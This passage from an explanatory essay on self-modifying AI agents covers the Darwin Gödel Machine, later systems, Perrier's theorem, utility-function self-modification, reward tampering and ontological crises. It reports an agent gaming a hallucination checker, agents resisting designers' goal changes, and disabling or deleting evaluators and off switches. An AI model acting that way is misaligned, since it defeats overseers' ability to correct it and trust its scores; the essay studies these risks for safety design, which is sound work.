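4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more tasks and joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

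The agents could change their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model's weights, the rule for selecting parents or how the archive was maintained. Zhang and colleagues also ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits access to the host computer, and set strict time limits.

The paper describes the boundary slightly inconsistently. The safety discussion limits the changes to the agent's own Python code, but the ethics statement also mentions "evaluation harnesses", the programs that run the tests. This difference matters a great deal for protection because an agent that can edit its tests can raise its score without getting better at coding.

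The ability to edit code is protected differently. An agent is free to rewrite the parts this ability depends on, and some agents break them. The system then drops the broken agent and continues from another one in the archive. This works because a copy of every earlier success remains and a failed agent does no harm outside its sandbox. The same method would not work for a robot that disabled its own off switch, which could not be undone by starting again from an earlier copy.

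### What the edits achieved

The benchmarks were SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one of them, the best agent solved far more tasks than the first.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, subset used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
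| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |

On Polyglot, the 30.7% score on the full set is more reliable than the 38.0% score on 50 tasks. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent that was also lucky, and a gap of this size is about what we would expect from luck on 50 tasks.

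For the last two rows, the researchers ran the finished agents with other models. Because the SWE-bench search had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much of the improvement must come from the edited code rather than a special fit with that model. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2%, although the search had not used Polyglot tasks to select it.

Two simpler versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent made every modification, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, so a bad change made later improvements harder. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored below their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them.

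None of these scores measures whether a safeguard is still in place after an edit. Removing an unused safety check would leave the score unchanged, or raise it slightly if the check took time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents.

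### A check within the agent's reach

The researchers also tried the DGM on a safety problem, the tendency of language models to hallucinate, or make things up. In one reported case, an agent got a better score by changing the part that checked for hallucination instead of correcting the behaviour, much as the server-room agent got a better score by overwriting a board.

A scoring program kept outside the editable code can still give wrong results if editable code supplies its data. Suppose a fixed program reads a log every day to confirm that an off switch works, and an editable program writes the log. If an edit makes the editable program always write "working", the check will pass even if the switch is dead. Designers therefore have to keep everything that could alter the check's evidence out of the editable code, including the code that collects and stores the records. GOLEM's Tester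 has the same weakness if a replaceable Memory Manager controls its data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. This part would resemble GOLEM's fixed components. It would need reliable evidence and a way to stop programs that run on other machines.

### Where later systems drew the line

When the DGM appeared, self-modifying systems already differed in which of their parts were fixed and which were editable. SICA, a coding agent from 2025, edits its own full Python code, but it builds each change on its best version so far and lacks the DGM's open-ended search. Gödel Agent changes its own functions in memory while it runs, and according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it can also edit its self-modification procedure. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern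 Agentic Systems* (2026).

The Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025 kept roughly the same parts fixed as the DGM but used a different fixed rule for selecting parents. It scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. If agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its clade solves only 30%, and agent B solves 40% but its clade solves 60%, the DGM would tend to select A and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to select B. To allow for luck, it represents each clade's success rate by a probability distribution, draws a random number from each distribution and expands the clade with the highest number.

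*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes a theorem behind this choice. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of the clade measure could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from test results. If the tests don't check the off switch, all of an agent's descendants can lose it without changing the estimate.

*Hyperagents* (2026) makes more of the system editable than the DGM does. In the DGM, each parent edits its own code but follows a fixed routine of reading logs, proposing a feature and implementing it. A hyperagent combines the program that performs tasks and the program that creates modified agents into one editable whole, so it can also change how it produces later changes. The archive and the open-ended search remain. In the DGM, a designer could rely on an instruction in the modification routine to protect a component,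 but a hyperagent might remove that instruction.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob et al., 2026) also brings the evaluators into the improvement loop. It objects that earlier methods assume a fixed test will remain valid as the agent improves. This worry is reasonable, since a fixed definition can become outdated for the same reason. But a test of whether the off switch works is also an evaluator, so a designer who wants to keep that test fixed would have to exclude it from the loop.

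Designers have a practical incentive to make evaluators editable. University of Cambridge's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) reports that self-improving systems tend to get better for a while and then level off, at a point that generally depends on the quality of the system and on how well its designers measure improvement. Once a fixed test limits a system, its designers gain capability by changing the test, but they lose the fixed standard they could have used to notice damage to the system.

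### Perrier's theorem

Goertzel's series of parents and grandparents had to end somewhere, and the preprint *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) tries to give a general reason. Perrier argues that every modification needs something that stays the same while it happens, and calls this a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. By this argument, a system that also modifies its supplement would lose any unconditional basis for calling its later versions the same system.

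The formal model represents the possible states of a system as elements of a vector space. Three linear operators act on them:

- U updates the system.
- D tells its states or features apart by giving them different labels.
- R produces the system's description of itself.

The order of two operations may matter. In the product DU, the system first updates and then applies the labels, while in UD it applies the labels first. The commutator measures the difference:

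[U, D] = UD − DU.

If it is zero, the operators commute, and the update preserves the distinctions that D draws. The theorem assumes that R is a finite combination, by sums and products, of D and operators that commute with U. It then follows that

[U, R] = Σ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ,

where the operators Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on how R is put together. In words, if a self-description consists of the system's own distinctions, and updates disturb those distinctions, then updates generally disturb the self-description too. The exception is when the terms of the sum cancel or vanish.

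The proof applies a product rule like the one in calculus. If R is D², for example,

[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D],

and both terms contain [U, D]. The same rule handles longer products. A corollary puts the result in terms of a single state s: describing the updated state gives RUs, updating the old description gives URs, and the two differ whenever [U, R]s is not zero.

The algebra is correct, but it also applies to many systems that don't rewrite themselves. Suppose, for example, that a counter's update U adds one, and D multiplies each state by the number it shows. Starting from 5, applying D and then U gives 5 times the state "6", while applying U and then D gives 6 times the same state. U and D don't commute, even though the counter hasn't changed how it tells numbers apart. The condition [U, D] ≠ 0 therefore doesn't distinguish a rewritten measuring device from an ordinary change in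 what it measures.

### How much the assumptions contribute

Perrier treats cancellation as exceptional. It would be for operators picked at random, but an engineer who protects a component is trying to cause it. In a hypothetical system with an off switch and two versions of its software, each update changes the version and leaves the switch unchanged.

| State | Label from D | State after the update |
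|---|---|---|
| Switch works, version 1 | 1 | Switch works, version 2 |
| Switch works, version 2 | 2 | Switch works, version 1 |
| Switch broken, version 1 | 3 | Switch broken, version 2 |
| Switch broken, version 2 | 4 | Switch broken, version 1 |

The update changes every label, so U and D do not commute. The update does not preserve a self-description that gives the exact label. But the system can form a coarser description from the same labels, in which 1 and 2 mean "works" and 3 and 4 mean "broken". The update preserves this description perfectly, because the terms in the theorem's sum cancel.

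The example is also a problem for "class A", the preprint's name for the systems its main conclusions cover. In such a system, the update fails to commute with each of the basic distinctions that make up D, and the self-description is a combination of the kind the theorem requires. The four-state system meets both conditions, yet U, D and R all preserve the distinction between a working and a broken switch. The system therefore has an unconditional identity by Perrier's definition.

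The preprint sometimes describes strong self-modification more broadly, as the case where no identity-preserving structure survives. This description would exclude the example, but it would also make the loss of a stable identity an assumption instead of a result. Systems also fall outside class A if they define their features by fixed external references or by holistic representations that match no particular test.

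Perrier places the DGM outside the class because some fixed supplement remains. This is consistent with the DGM's fixed selection rule and archive, and GOLEM's fixed parts would place it outside the class too. For designers, the theorem offers a modest warning that a definition of a protected component should use distinctions that the permitted updates don't change. In the four-state system, a definition based on a working switch would survive the updates, while one based on software versions would fail.

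The argument that superintelligence belongs to class A depends on a further assumption, "maximal adaptivity", under which updates can reach every component. Perrier infers from this that no part stays fixed. But a system may be able to change each of its parts without changing all of them in any one update. It could have full access to the code for its off switch and still never change it, if it had a reason not to.

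## Agents that protect their own utility function

A system with full access to its own code may still leave part of it alone if changing that part would work against its goal. The most obvious such part is the goal itself. An agent that wants to produce items has a reason to keep that goal, since a later version of itself with a different goal would probably produce fewer. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will generally protect their goals for this reason. If he is right, designers would not have to list the goal as a protected component or penalize changes to it, because the agent's way of evaluating the future would already lead it to protect the goal.

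Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter put this argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They compared three ways an agent might evaluate the future and found that only one reliably protects the agent's goal.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other chooses the utility function that the agent will have at the next step:

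aₜ = (world action, uₜ₊₁).

In one version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, and it keeps its goal unchanged by choosing the function it already has. In a second version, the agent chooses its next policy instead. Both versions exaggerate the agent's power by letting it make almost any change at any time, so a guarantee for this agent also applies to weaker ones.

Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later steps. At step t, the three kinds of agent maximize these expected sums over all later steps k:

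hedonistic: Σ γ^(k−t) uₖ₊₁(history up to k)
ignorant: Σ γ^(k−t) uₜ(history up to k), if the present policy chooses every action
realistic: Σ γ^(k−t) uₜ(history up to k), if each action comes from the policy in force at the time.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function, but an ignorant agent assumes that a rewrite will not affect its later behaviour.

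In a hypothetical example, an agent runs a factory for ten steps, without discounting. Its utility function gives 0.7 for each step in which the factory produces items. Before starting, the agent can replace this function with one that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to run the machines, so we assume it would leave them off.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
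|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Either |
| Realistic | 7 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The ignorant agent gives the rewrite a value of 7 because it expects to keep producing items afterwards. AIXI made a similar mistake in the lever example, where it expected to pull the second lever after the anvil had destroyed its computer.

Everitt and his co-authors prove a theorem for each agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant function is always optimal, since this scores 1 at every step and no policy can do better. An ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it rewrites itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt later policies whose actions are just as good by the original utility function.

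The proof of the last theorem works one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, and it considers a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. Because that observation has some chance of occurring, choosing the successor gives a lower expected score than keeping the current policy, so an optimal agent does not choose it. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

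*Model-based Utility Functions* had already proved that an agent that would rewrite itself only for a strict improvement will never do so. But this also holds for an ignorant agent, which sees rewriting itself and refraining as equally good. The later theorem is stronger because it holds for a realistic agent no matter how it breaks ties.

### Conditions for a realistic agent

The theorem protects the agent's behaviour as measured by its original goal. It allows harmless changes, such as a faster program that makes the same choices, and it allows successors that would act badly only in situations the agent's own choices rule out. It does not show that the original goal was a good one. If the designers later want the factory to make something else, the realistic agent has a reason to resist, because the new product would score 0 by the agent's present utility function.

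Similar problems arise when designers want an agent's goal to improve with experience. If learning replaces the utility function, a realistic agent would rather modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

The theorem also depends on "modification independence", which means that the utility function and the agent's predictions about the world depend on rewrites only through the actions that follow from them. A new program that makes the same choices as the old one but overheats the memory breaks this condition. Everitt and his co-authors defend the condition for predictions by assuming that the agent's internals have some integrity, which is part of what a hardware safeguard is supposed to ensure. They also assume that the agent knows what each rewrite will do, and say that learning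 these consequences is an important next step.

### Utility functions over a learned model

A realistic agent keeps its utility function, but if that function scores observations, the agent may still falsify them with a delusion box, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does. *Model-based Utility Functions* therefore proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. Since the designers do not know what the model will look like, they write a specification that the agent matches to something in the model. For example, the utility could be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, with a description of John Smith that lets the agent find him in the model.

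One worked example shows why this discourages self-deception. The environment contains a state that is either true or false. Every fourth step the environment sets it at random, and it stays the same in between. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next state. By watching, it can be certain of three steps in four and has to guess the fourth, so its average score is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

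The agent also has a delusion box. If it left the box on, it could no longer follow the real state and would score only 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

The agent has an incentive to leave the box off because it needs fresh information. In a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model could switch on the box without losing any score. Hibbard supports the design with two examples and does not claim a general proof. The specification may also match nothing in the model, in which case the agent either fails or keeps looking.

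Everitt and Hutter's companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that a utility function over states does not guarantee accurate observation, because a state can include the agent's own delusion. If utility is the reward the agent observes in that state, the agent can maximize it by fixing the observed reward at 1. The designers therefore still have to specify a function that depends on the underlying state of the world and ignores the delusion.

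### Learning what an upgrade is worth

Real agents have limited computing power, so an agent cannot work out what it would decide with a faster processor by running that processor's calculations on its current one. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes that the agent instead learn the value of upgrades from its own history.

The agent looks back at each action it took and calculates how much utility followed. For an action at step i, seen from the present step t, this past value is

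(uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i)uₜ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)).

The division puts short and long records on the same scale. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations, then looks for the most probable program that could have produced the history. This program, called its self-model, predicts the value that will follow each possible next action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value.

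Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent once added memory. In the two steps before the upgrade it earned 0.4 each time, and in the two steps after it earned 0.8. The values are

before: (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.8
after: (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.25) = 1.6.

If the self-model attributes the difference to the extra memory, it will predict a gain from similar upgrades. Hibbard compares this to chess, where people can use the known relationship between a program's search depth and playing strength to predict how well an improved program will play before building it. In this version of the design, a single program models both the agent and its environment, so the agent can also learn from upgrades it sees in other agents.

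Hibbard explains in his book that the usual way of planning ahead cannot express damage to the agent or the value of protecting itself, for the same reason that it cannot express an upgrade. A self-modeling agent could learn that losing memory lowers its utility. But its self-model, like AIXI's programs, may never represent the memory chip as an object. The agent also learns only from damage it has survived, unless it can generalize from other agents.

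### Protecting the source of reward

Hibbard wants the utility function to come from human values, which the agent learns by modelling people. The agent could then raise its score by making people easier to please. Designers could prevent this by judging all outcomes by people's values at one fixed time, but then the agent would not follow later changes in what people want. If its design regularly moved that time forward, the agent would have a reason to remove the updates, because it chooses each action by the values in force when it acts.

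His solution is to judge each action by the values people held just before it. The agent then checks whether the same events would score higher under people's later values. If so, it may record the action's value as zero, depending on which of three conditions the designers chose.

Suppose the events after an action score 0.50 by people's earlier values, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.65 by their values at the next three steps. The differences from the first score are −0.10, −0.10 and +0.15.

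| Condition | Calculation | Value recorded |
|---|---|---|
| No difference may be above zero | +0.15 is above zero | 0 |
| The average may not be above zero | The sum is −0.05 | 0.50 |
| The sum may not be above zero when later differences count for more | −0.10 − 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.15 = +0.15 | 0 |

This is a fixed definition of damage to the source of reward, and it has the weaknesses of other fixed conditions. The comparison measures a change in people's values but does not show whether the agent caused it. Under the strictest condition, an unrelated change in fashion could reduce a harmless action's value to zero. An action that taught people to enjoy music could also have its value reduced to zero, even if they were glad of it.

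The rule also assigns zeros only to past actions, so whether it deters new kinds of manipulation depends on how well the self-model generalizes from those actions. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the rule would deter them.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect optimization. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. It measures how much future value the agent could lose at step t, compared with the best it could achieve from there. With utilities between 0 and 1, the most any agent can lose is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

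| Imperfection of size ε | Limit on the loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions worth up to ε less than the best | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.24 at step 31, 10 from step 67 |
| Has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Predicts observations with probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |

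The loss of an agent that discounts the future too steeply also has a limit that does not grow with time. These errors of knowledge do not build up because each later version of the agent still chooses the best action according to the same, nearly correct knowledge. Errors in choosing can build up because discounting makes later losses count for little at earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts for only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01, at step 1.

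Tětek and colleagues show that the limit on errors in choosing is nearly exact by constructing a chain of policies, each selecting the next. With the numbers in the table, the agent behaves perfectly for 66 steps and does nothing useful from then on. At the start, this plan is within 0.01 of the best possible plan, so the agent may accept it.

The same tolerance can lead an agent to accept the risk of a rare hardware fault. Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance at the first step, and a proposed successor would lose all future value if it occurred. That value is 9 when the agent makes its choice, so the expected loss is 0.009. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 could adopt the successor even though it had predicted the fault correctly.

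These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. The contrast with agents that cannot rewrite themselves also depends on how one defines a small mistake. The self-modifying agent must be within ε of the best plan only at the start, but the guarantee for the other agent requires it to stay within ε in every situation. Without that stricter requirement, a fixed policy could also include an instruction to stop work at step 67. The problem therefore comes from discounting distant losses as well as from rewriting.

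The discount may be harmless if the designers really care less about the future. It is more serious if they added it only to make planning manageable. Tětek and colleagues also left out any way for humans to correct the agent, and they see their result as a reason for more research on such methods.

Later work suggests that self-modification could make correction less effective even if people could still correct the agent. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies the family of predictive models that an agent can reach by rewriting itself. General guarantees that the agent can learn from a limited amount of data hold only if the family's capacity, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary patterns, stays bounded. If the agent can reach a model that fits any ten corrections perfectly, its success on those ten is little evidence of how it will handle an eleventh. *Agentic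 Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to safety and argues that changes that raise expected utility can leave an agent unable to generalize from feedback. A particular agent may still learn without a general guarantee, but keeping its original goal does not ensure that it will.

### The hardware that computes the goal

In a typical learning system, the reward function is a program on a nearby computer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) treats this computer as part of the world that the agent can change. It recommends that the agent predict the results of its plans and score those results with its current reward function, as a realistic agent does.

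*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses tampering with diagrams whose arrows show what can influence what. An agent has a reason to tamper with something only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a chain runs through the program that will compute tomorrow's reward. Scoring tomorrow's events with today's program removes that direct chain. An agent that also considers how its later self will behave still has a reason to influence the program, but only to preserve it. The paper treats tampering with the program's inputs as a separate problem that needs its own solution.

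They describe their designs as robust to reward tampering however capable the agent becomes. This is a strong answer to the problem of fixed definitions, since a stronger search cannot find a way to gain from tampering if none exists. But the diagram has to include every relevant influence, and an agent with no reason to tamper could still do damage accidentally, for example by overheating the evaluator's computer while running the factory.

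The 2016 model covers some physical damage. If a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, Everitt and his co-authors count this as self-modification, because the damage changes the rover's later actions. A realistic rover that foresaw the damage would avoid the rock if it needed the computer to achieve its goal.

That condition may not hold for the evaluator itself. Suppose the factory agent has worked out a fixed routine that produces 0.7 a step in every situation it expects. It could replace itself with the routine, erase the program that computes its goal, and still score 7. The theorem permits this because the routine's actions are as good as the agent's were. If shutting down the evaluator freed enough electricity to raise output to 0.75 a step, the agent would score 7.5 and would then have a reason to shut it down. (The saving breaks modification independence, so the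 theorem no longer applies, but the realistic agent would still calculate that the change is better.) A Gödel machine may delete its proof searcher for the same reason. The agent continues to act according to its goal, but it no longer has the component the designer wanted to protect.

A realistic agent is more likely to keep its evaluator if it expects surprises, because a fixed routine may handle them badly. But the agent may be unable to keep this hardware even if it wants to. *Model-based Utility Functions* leaves the physical machine out of its framework and acknowledges that other agents might corrupt it. Hibbard later suggested giving an agent a small secure memory that the environment cannot read or change. The agent would use secret keys stored there to detect changes to a larger, vulnerable memory. It would then have a reason to guard the secure memory, but its designers would first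 have to build a memory that nothing in the environment could read or change.

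## Ontological crises and definitions written in an outdated model

Hibbard's agent searches its learned model for whatever fits a description its designers wrote. This works as long as the model contains something that fits. But a more capable agent may adopt a better model, one that divides the world into different objects. The argument that this undermines a fixed definition has five steps:

1. The designers write the definition in terms of the objects in one model, such as boards and memory units.
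2. The agent later finds a model that predicts better and contains different objects, such as individual memory cells on many machines.
3. The agent now predicts the results of its actions with the new model, so the definition can affect its choices only through a translation between the new states and the old terms.
4. Several translations agree about every situation the agent has met so far but disagree about situations that its new actions can produce.
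5. The wording of the definition does not determine which translation the agent uses.

If all five steps hold, what the agent protects depends on a translation that the designers never wrote. Perrier's theorem is about updates that disturb the distinctions in a self-description, but here the agent stops using those distinctions. The fourth step is the most disputed, because good concepts might carry over to a new model well enough that only one translation makes sense.

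### Maps between an old model and a new one

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when its goal is defined in a model it has replaced. His example is an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything. An agent like AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal concerns only its inputs, which keep the same form in every model. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, and the same is true of designers who want to protect a processor.

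He studies models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

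The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It can be probabilistic. For example, a new state might correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The agent values a new state by translating it and taking the expected value of the old utility function. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones but need not be an exact inverse of φ.

De Blanc wants each model to be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate the present state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. He therefore chooses the two maps that minimize

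Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all starting states. It is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

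His worked example is a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for the best maps from random starting points and got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave these results:

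| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Chance of returning to the same cell after translation there and back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 28% |
| 4 | 3 | 72% |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 100% |

The translated goal gives 1 to the new right-hand cell and 0 to the others, as most people would expect. De Blanc also observes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the end cells but overstated for the new middle cell, which usually comes back as one of its neighbours. If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the new fourth cell would be worth 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. A protected component that translated like the middle cell would count as half intact.

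De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so it does not cover an agent that gains new ones.

### Two translations of "memory unit 3"

Suppose the designers of the server-room agent had written the rule "memory unit 3 must not be destroyed", with the same penalty of 1,000 points. In the agent's old model, unit 3 is a single object that is either intact or destroyed. The agent can check whether it is intact by looking at a status lamp on the board or by requesting the unit's records.

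The agent then learns a more detailed model that contains only memory cells. The records start in cells on board 3, but storage software can spread them over several other machines and keep moving them. Once it does, board 3 is blank and its lamp is off, but queries still get the right answer.

| State in the new model | Lamp | Query | Translation by contents | Translation by board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
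| Records on board 3 | On | Answered | Intact | Intact |
| Records lost | Off | Unanswered | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Records on other machines, board 3 blank | Off | Answered | Intact | Destroyed |

All the old data come from the first two states, so both translations fit the data perfectly, but they differ on migration. An agent that translates by contents can move the records without penalty and then scrap the board, while an agent that translates by board loses 1,000 points if it moves them. If the board were about to fail, the second agent would have no reason to rescue the records, because it would incur the penalty either way.

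De Blanc's measure does choose between the two translations, but for a poor reason. Suppose the lamp is wrong 10% of the time and the query 1% of the time, in both models. To keep the calculation simple, consider only the action of waiting, which leaves every state as it is, and match each new state to exactly one old state. The two translations then differ only in the sensor terms. Calling the migrated unit intact conflicts with the lamp, and calling it destroyed conflicts with the query. For a sensor with error rate e, the cost of such a conflict in the term for the migrated state is (1 − 2e) × log₂((1 − e)/e), which gives

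intact: 0.8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.5 bits
destroyed: 0.98 × log₂ 99 ≈ 6.5 bits.

The other sensor term favours the same answer, so the method translates by contents. If the error rates were reversed, it would translate by board. Whether migration counts as destruction therefore depends on which sensor is more reliable, not on what the designers meant.

The method also has trouble telling duplicates apart. De Blanc requires the translation to depend on the structure of the models and not on the labels of their states. If units 3 and 4 behave identically, a translation that swaps them gets the same score as one that does not, so the agent may protect the wrong unit.

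### Material, function and causal history

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem using the Ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved by replacing its planks as they rotted, until none of the original wood was left. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes imagined that someone had kept the old planks and built a second ship from them. The repaired ship has a continuous history, the second ship has the original material, and either could do the original's job.

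These are three separate standards for whether a component has survived:

| What happens to the memory unit | Same material | Same function | Continuous causal history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software moves the records to other machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fire destroys the unit, and another team builds one that gives the same answers | No | Yes | No |
| A series of small updates gives the same chips a different job | Yes | No | Yes |

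A designer only has to decide which standard serves the purpose of protecting the unit, not which one captures its true identity. Function matters most for the code that reads an off switch, since any code that does the job reliably is acceptable. For a log of the agent's past actions, history matters more, because a forged log could return a correctly formatted response to every query. If a chip has a secret key built into it, the designer may want to protect that particular piece of silicon.

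"Memory unit 3" does not specify any of these choices. The distinction made no difference in the old model, because the material, function and history all stayed together on one board. Copying creates another problem, because two complete copies can both have the right function and a continuous history. The designers would then need to say whether the agent may delete one.

### Bridge hypotheses

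An agent can also learn about its memory from the inside, by recalling a record and noticing how long the recall takes. To use this evidence, it needs a belief about which physical parts perform the recall. The bridge hypotheses that Bensinger proposed as a remedy for AIXI are beliefs of this kind.

His example in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* is an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees a sequence of colours in groups of four. Cai assumes that it is the centre tile in a three-by-three grid, and that the four colours show the states of the four tiles next to it. It considers two explanations:

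- Each shade of tile always produces the same colour, but the laws by which tiles change have several exceptions.
- The laws are simple, with neighbouring grey and white tiles swapping shades, but a grey tile to the north looks black.

Both explanations fit every colour Cai has seen, but they make different predictions about the next ones. The first has a simple bridge and complicated physics, and the second has the reverse. Bensinger argues that an agent has to balance the two kinds of complexity. If it allows any bridge, however complicated, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each correspond to some complex experience. If it insists on very simple bridges, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

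Designers could avoid the issue by giving the agent a bridge axiom, a fixed link that it never questions. AIXI has such a link between its percepts and the world. Bensinger objects that designers are not certain how an agent's internal states arise from physics, and that preventing the agent from revising the link will not make their theory more accurate. He thinks revision is especially important if the agent's hardware is likely to change a lot.

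The migrated records show why. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that its records are on board 3 or on machine C. A technician pauses machine C for a second, and the agent finds that it cannot recall anything until the machine restarts. If it expected such a delay with probability 0.9 when the records are on C and 0.05 when they are not, its belief that they are on C rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 95%.

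An agent with the axiom "my records are on board 3" would learn nothing from the delay and might keep guarding a blank board.

Revisable bridges therefore help the agent find the component, but they do not help it decide whether moving it counts as damage. Although the definition's wording stays the same, the bridges also make it apply to whatever the agent believes is running its memory, so a mistaken belief can leave the real hardware unprotected.

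### Ontology identification

Ontology identification is the general problem of finding the objects of a goal inside a world model. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) proposed a test case in which an agent with vast computing power has to make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical description. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To isolate the problem, the article assumes that nothing in the environment can affect the agent's processor.

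Even this goal runs into two difficulties. The designers may be wrong about what carbon atoms are ultimately made of. Or they may know what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model, just as they might be unable to find a processor in one of AIXI's programs.

The article uses "AIXI-atomic", an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, to illustrate the first difficulty. Its designers can count diamonds directly in any of its hypotheses. But if the agent runs in our universe, it has to explain experiments in nuclear and quantum physics using only classical atoms. The simplest explanation available to it is a giant computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe that contains the computer, and nobody can easily predict what it would do in ours.

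An agent that considers only universes with fundamental carbon atoms behaves like one that cares only about such universes. Similarly, if the definition applied only to units that were basic objects in the model, an agent that had learned about memory cells would protect memory unit 3 only in the unlikely case that its new model was wrong.

According to Arbital, this kind of problem is likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an agent may find a more efficient way to represent familiar objects. A server-room agent could cause such a crisis just by reorganizing its records of where data are stored.

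A more detailed model also creates cases that the old definition did not cover. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The article compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Even an agent that knew all the physical facts could not tell from them which category the designers wanted.

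The article suggests several ways to make progress:

- Restrict the agent's hypotheses to a language in which people can find its categories.
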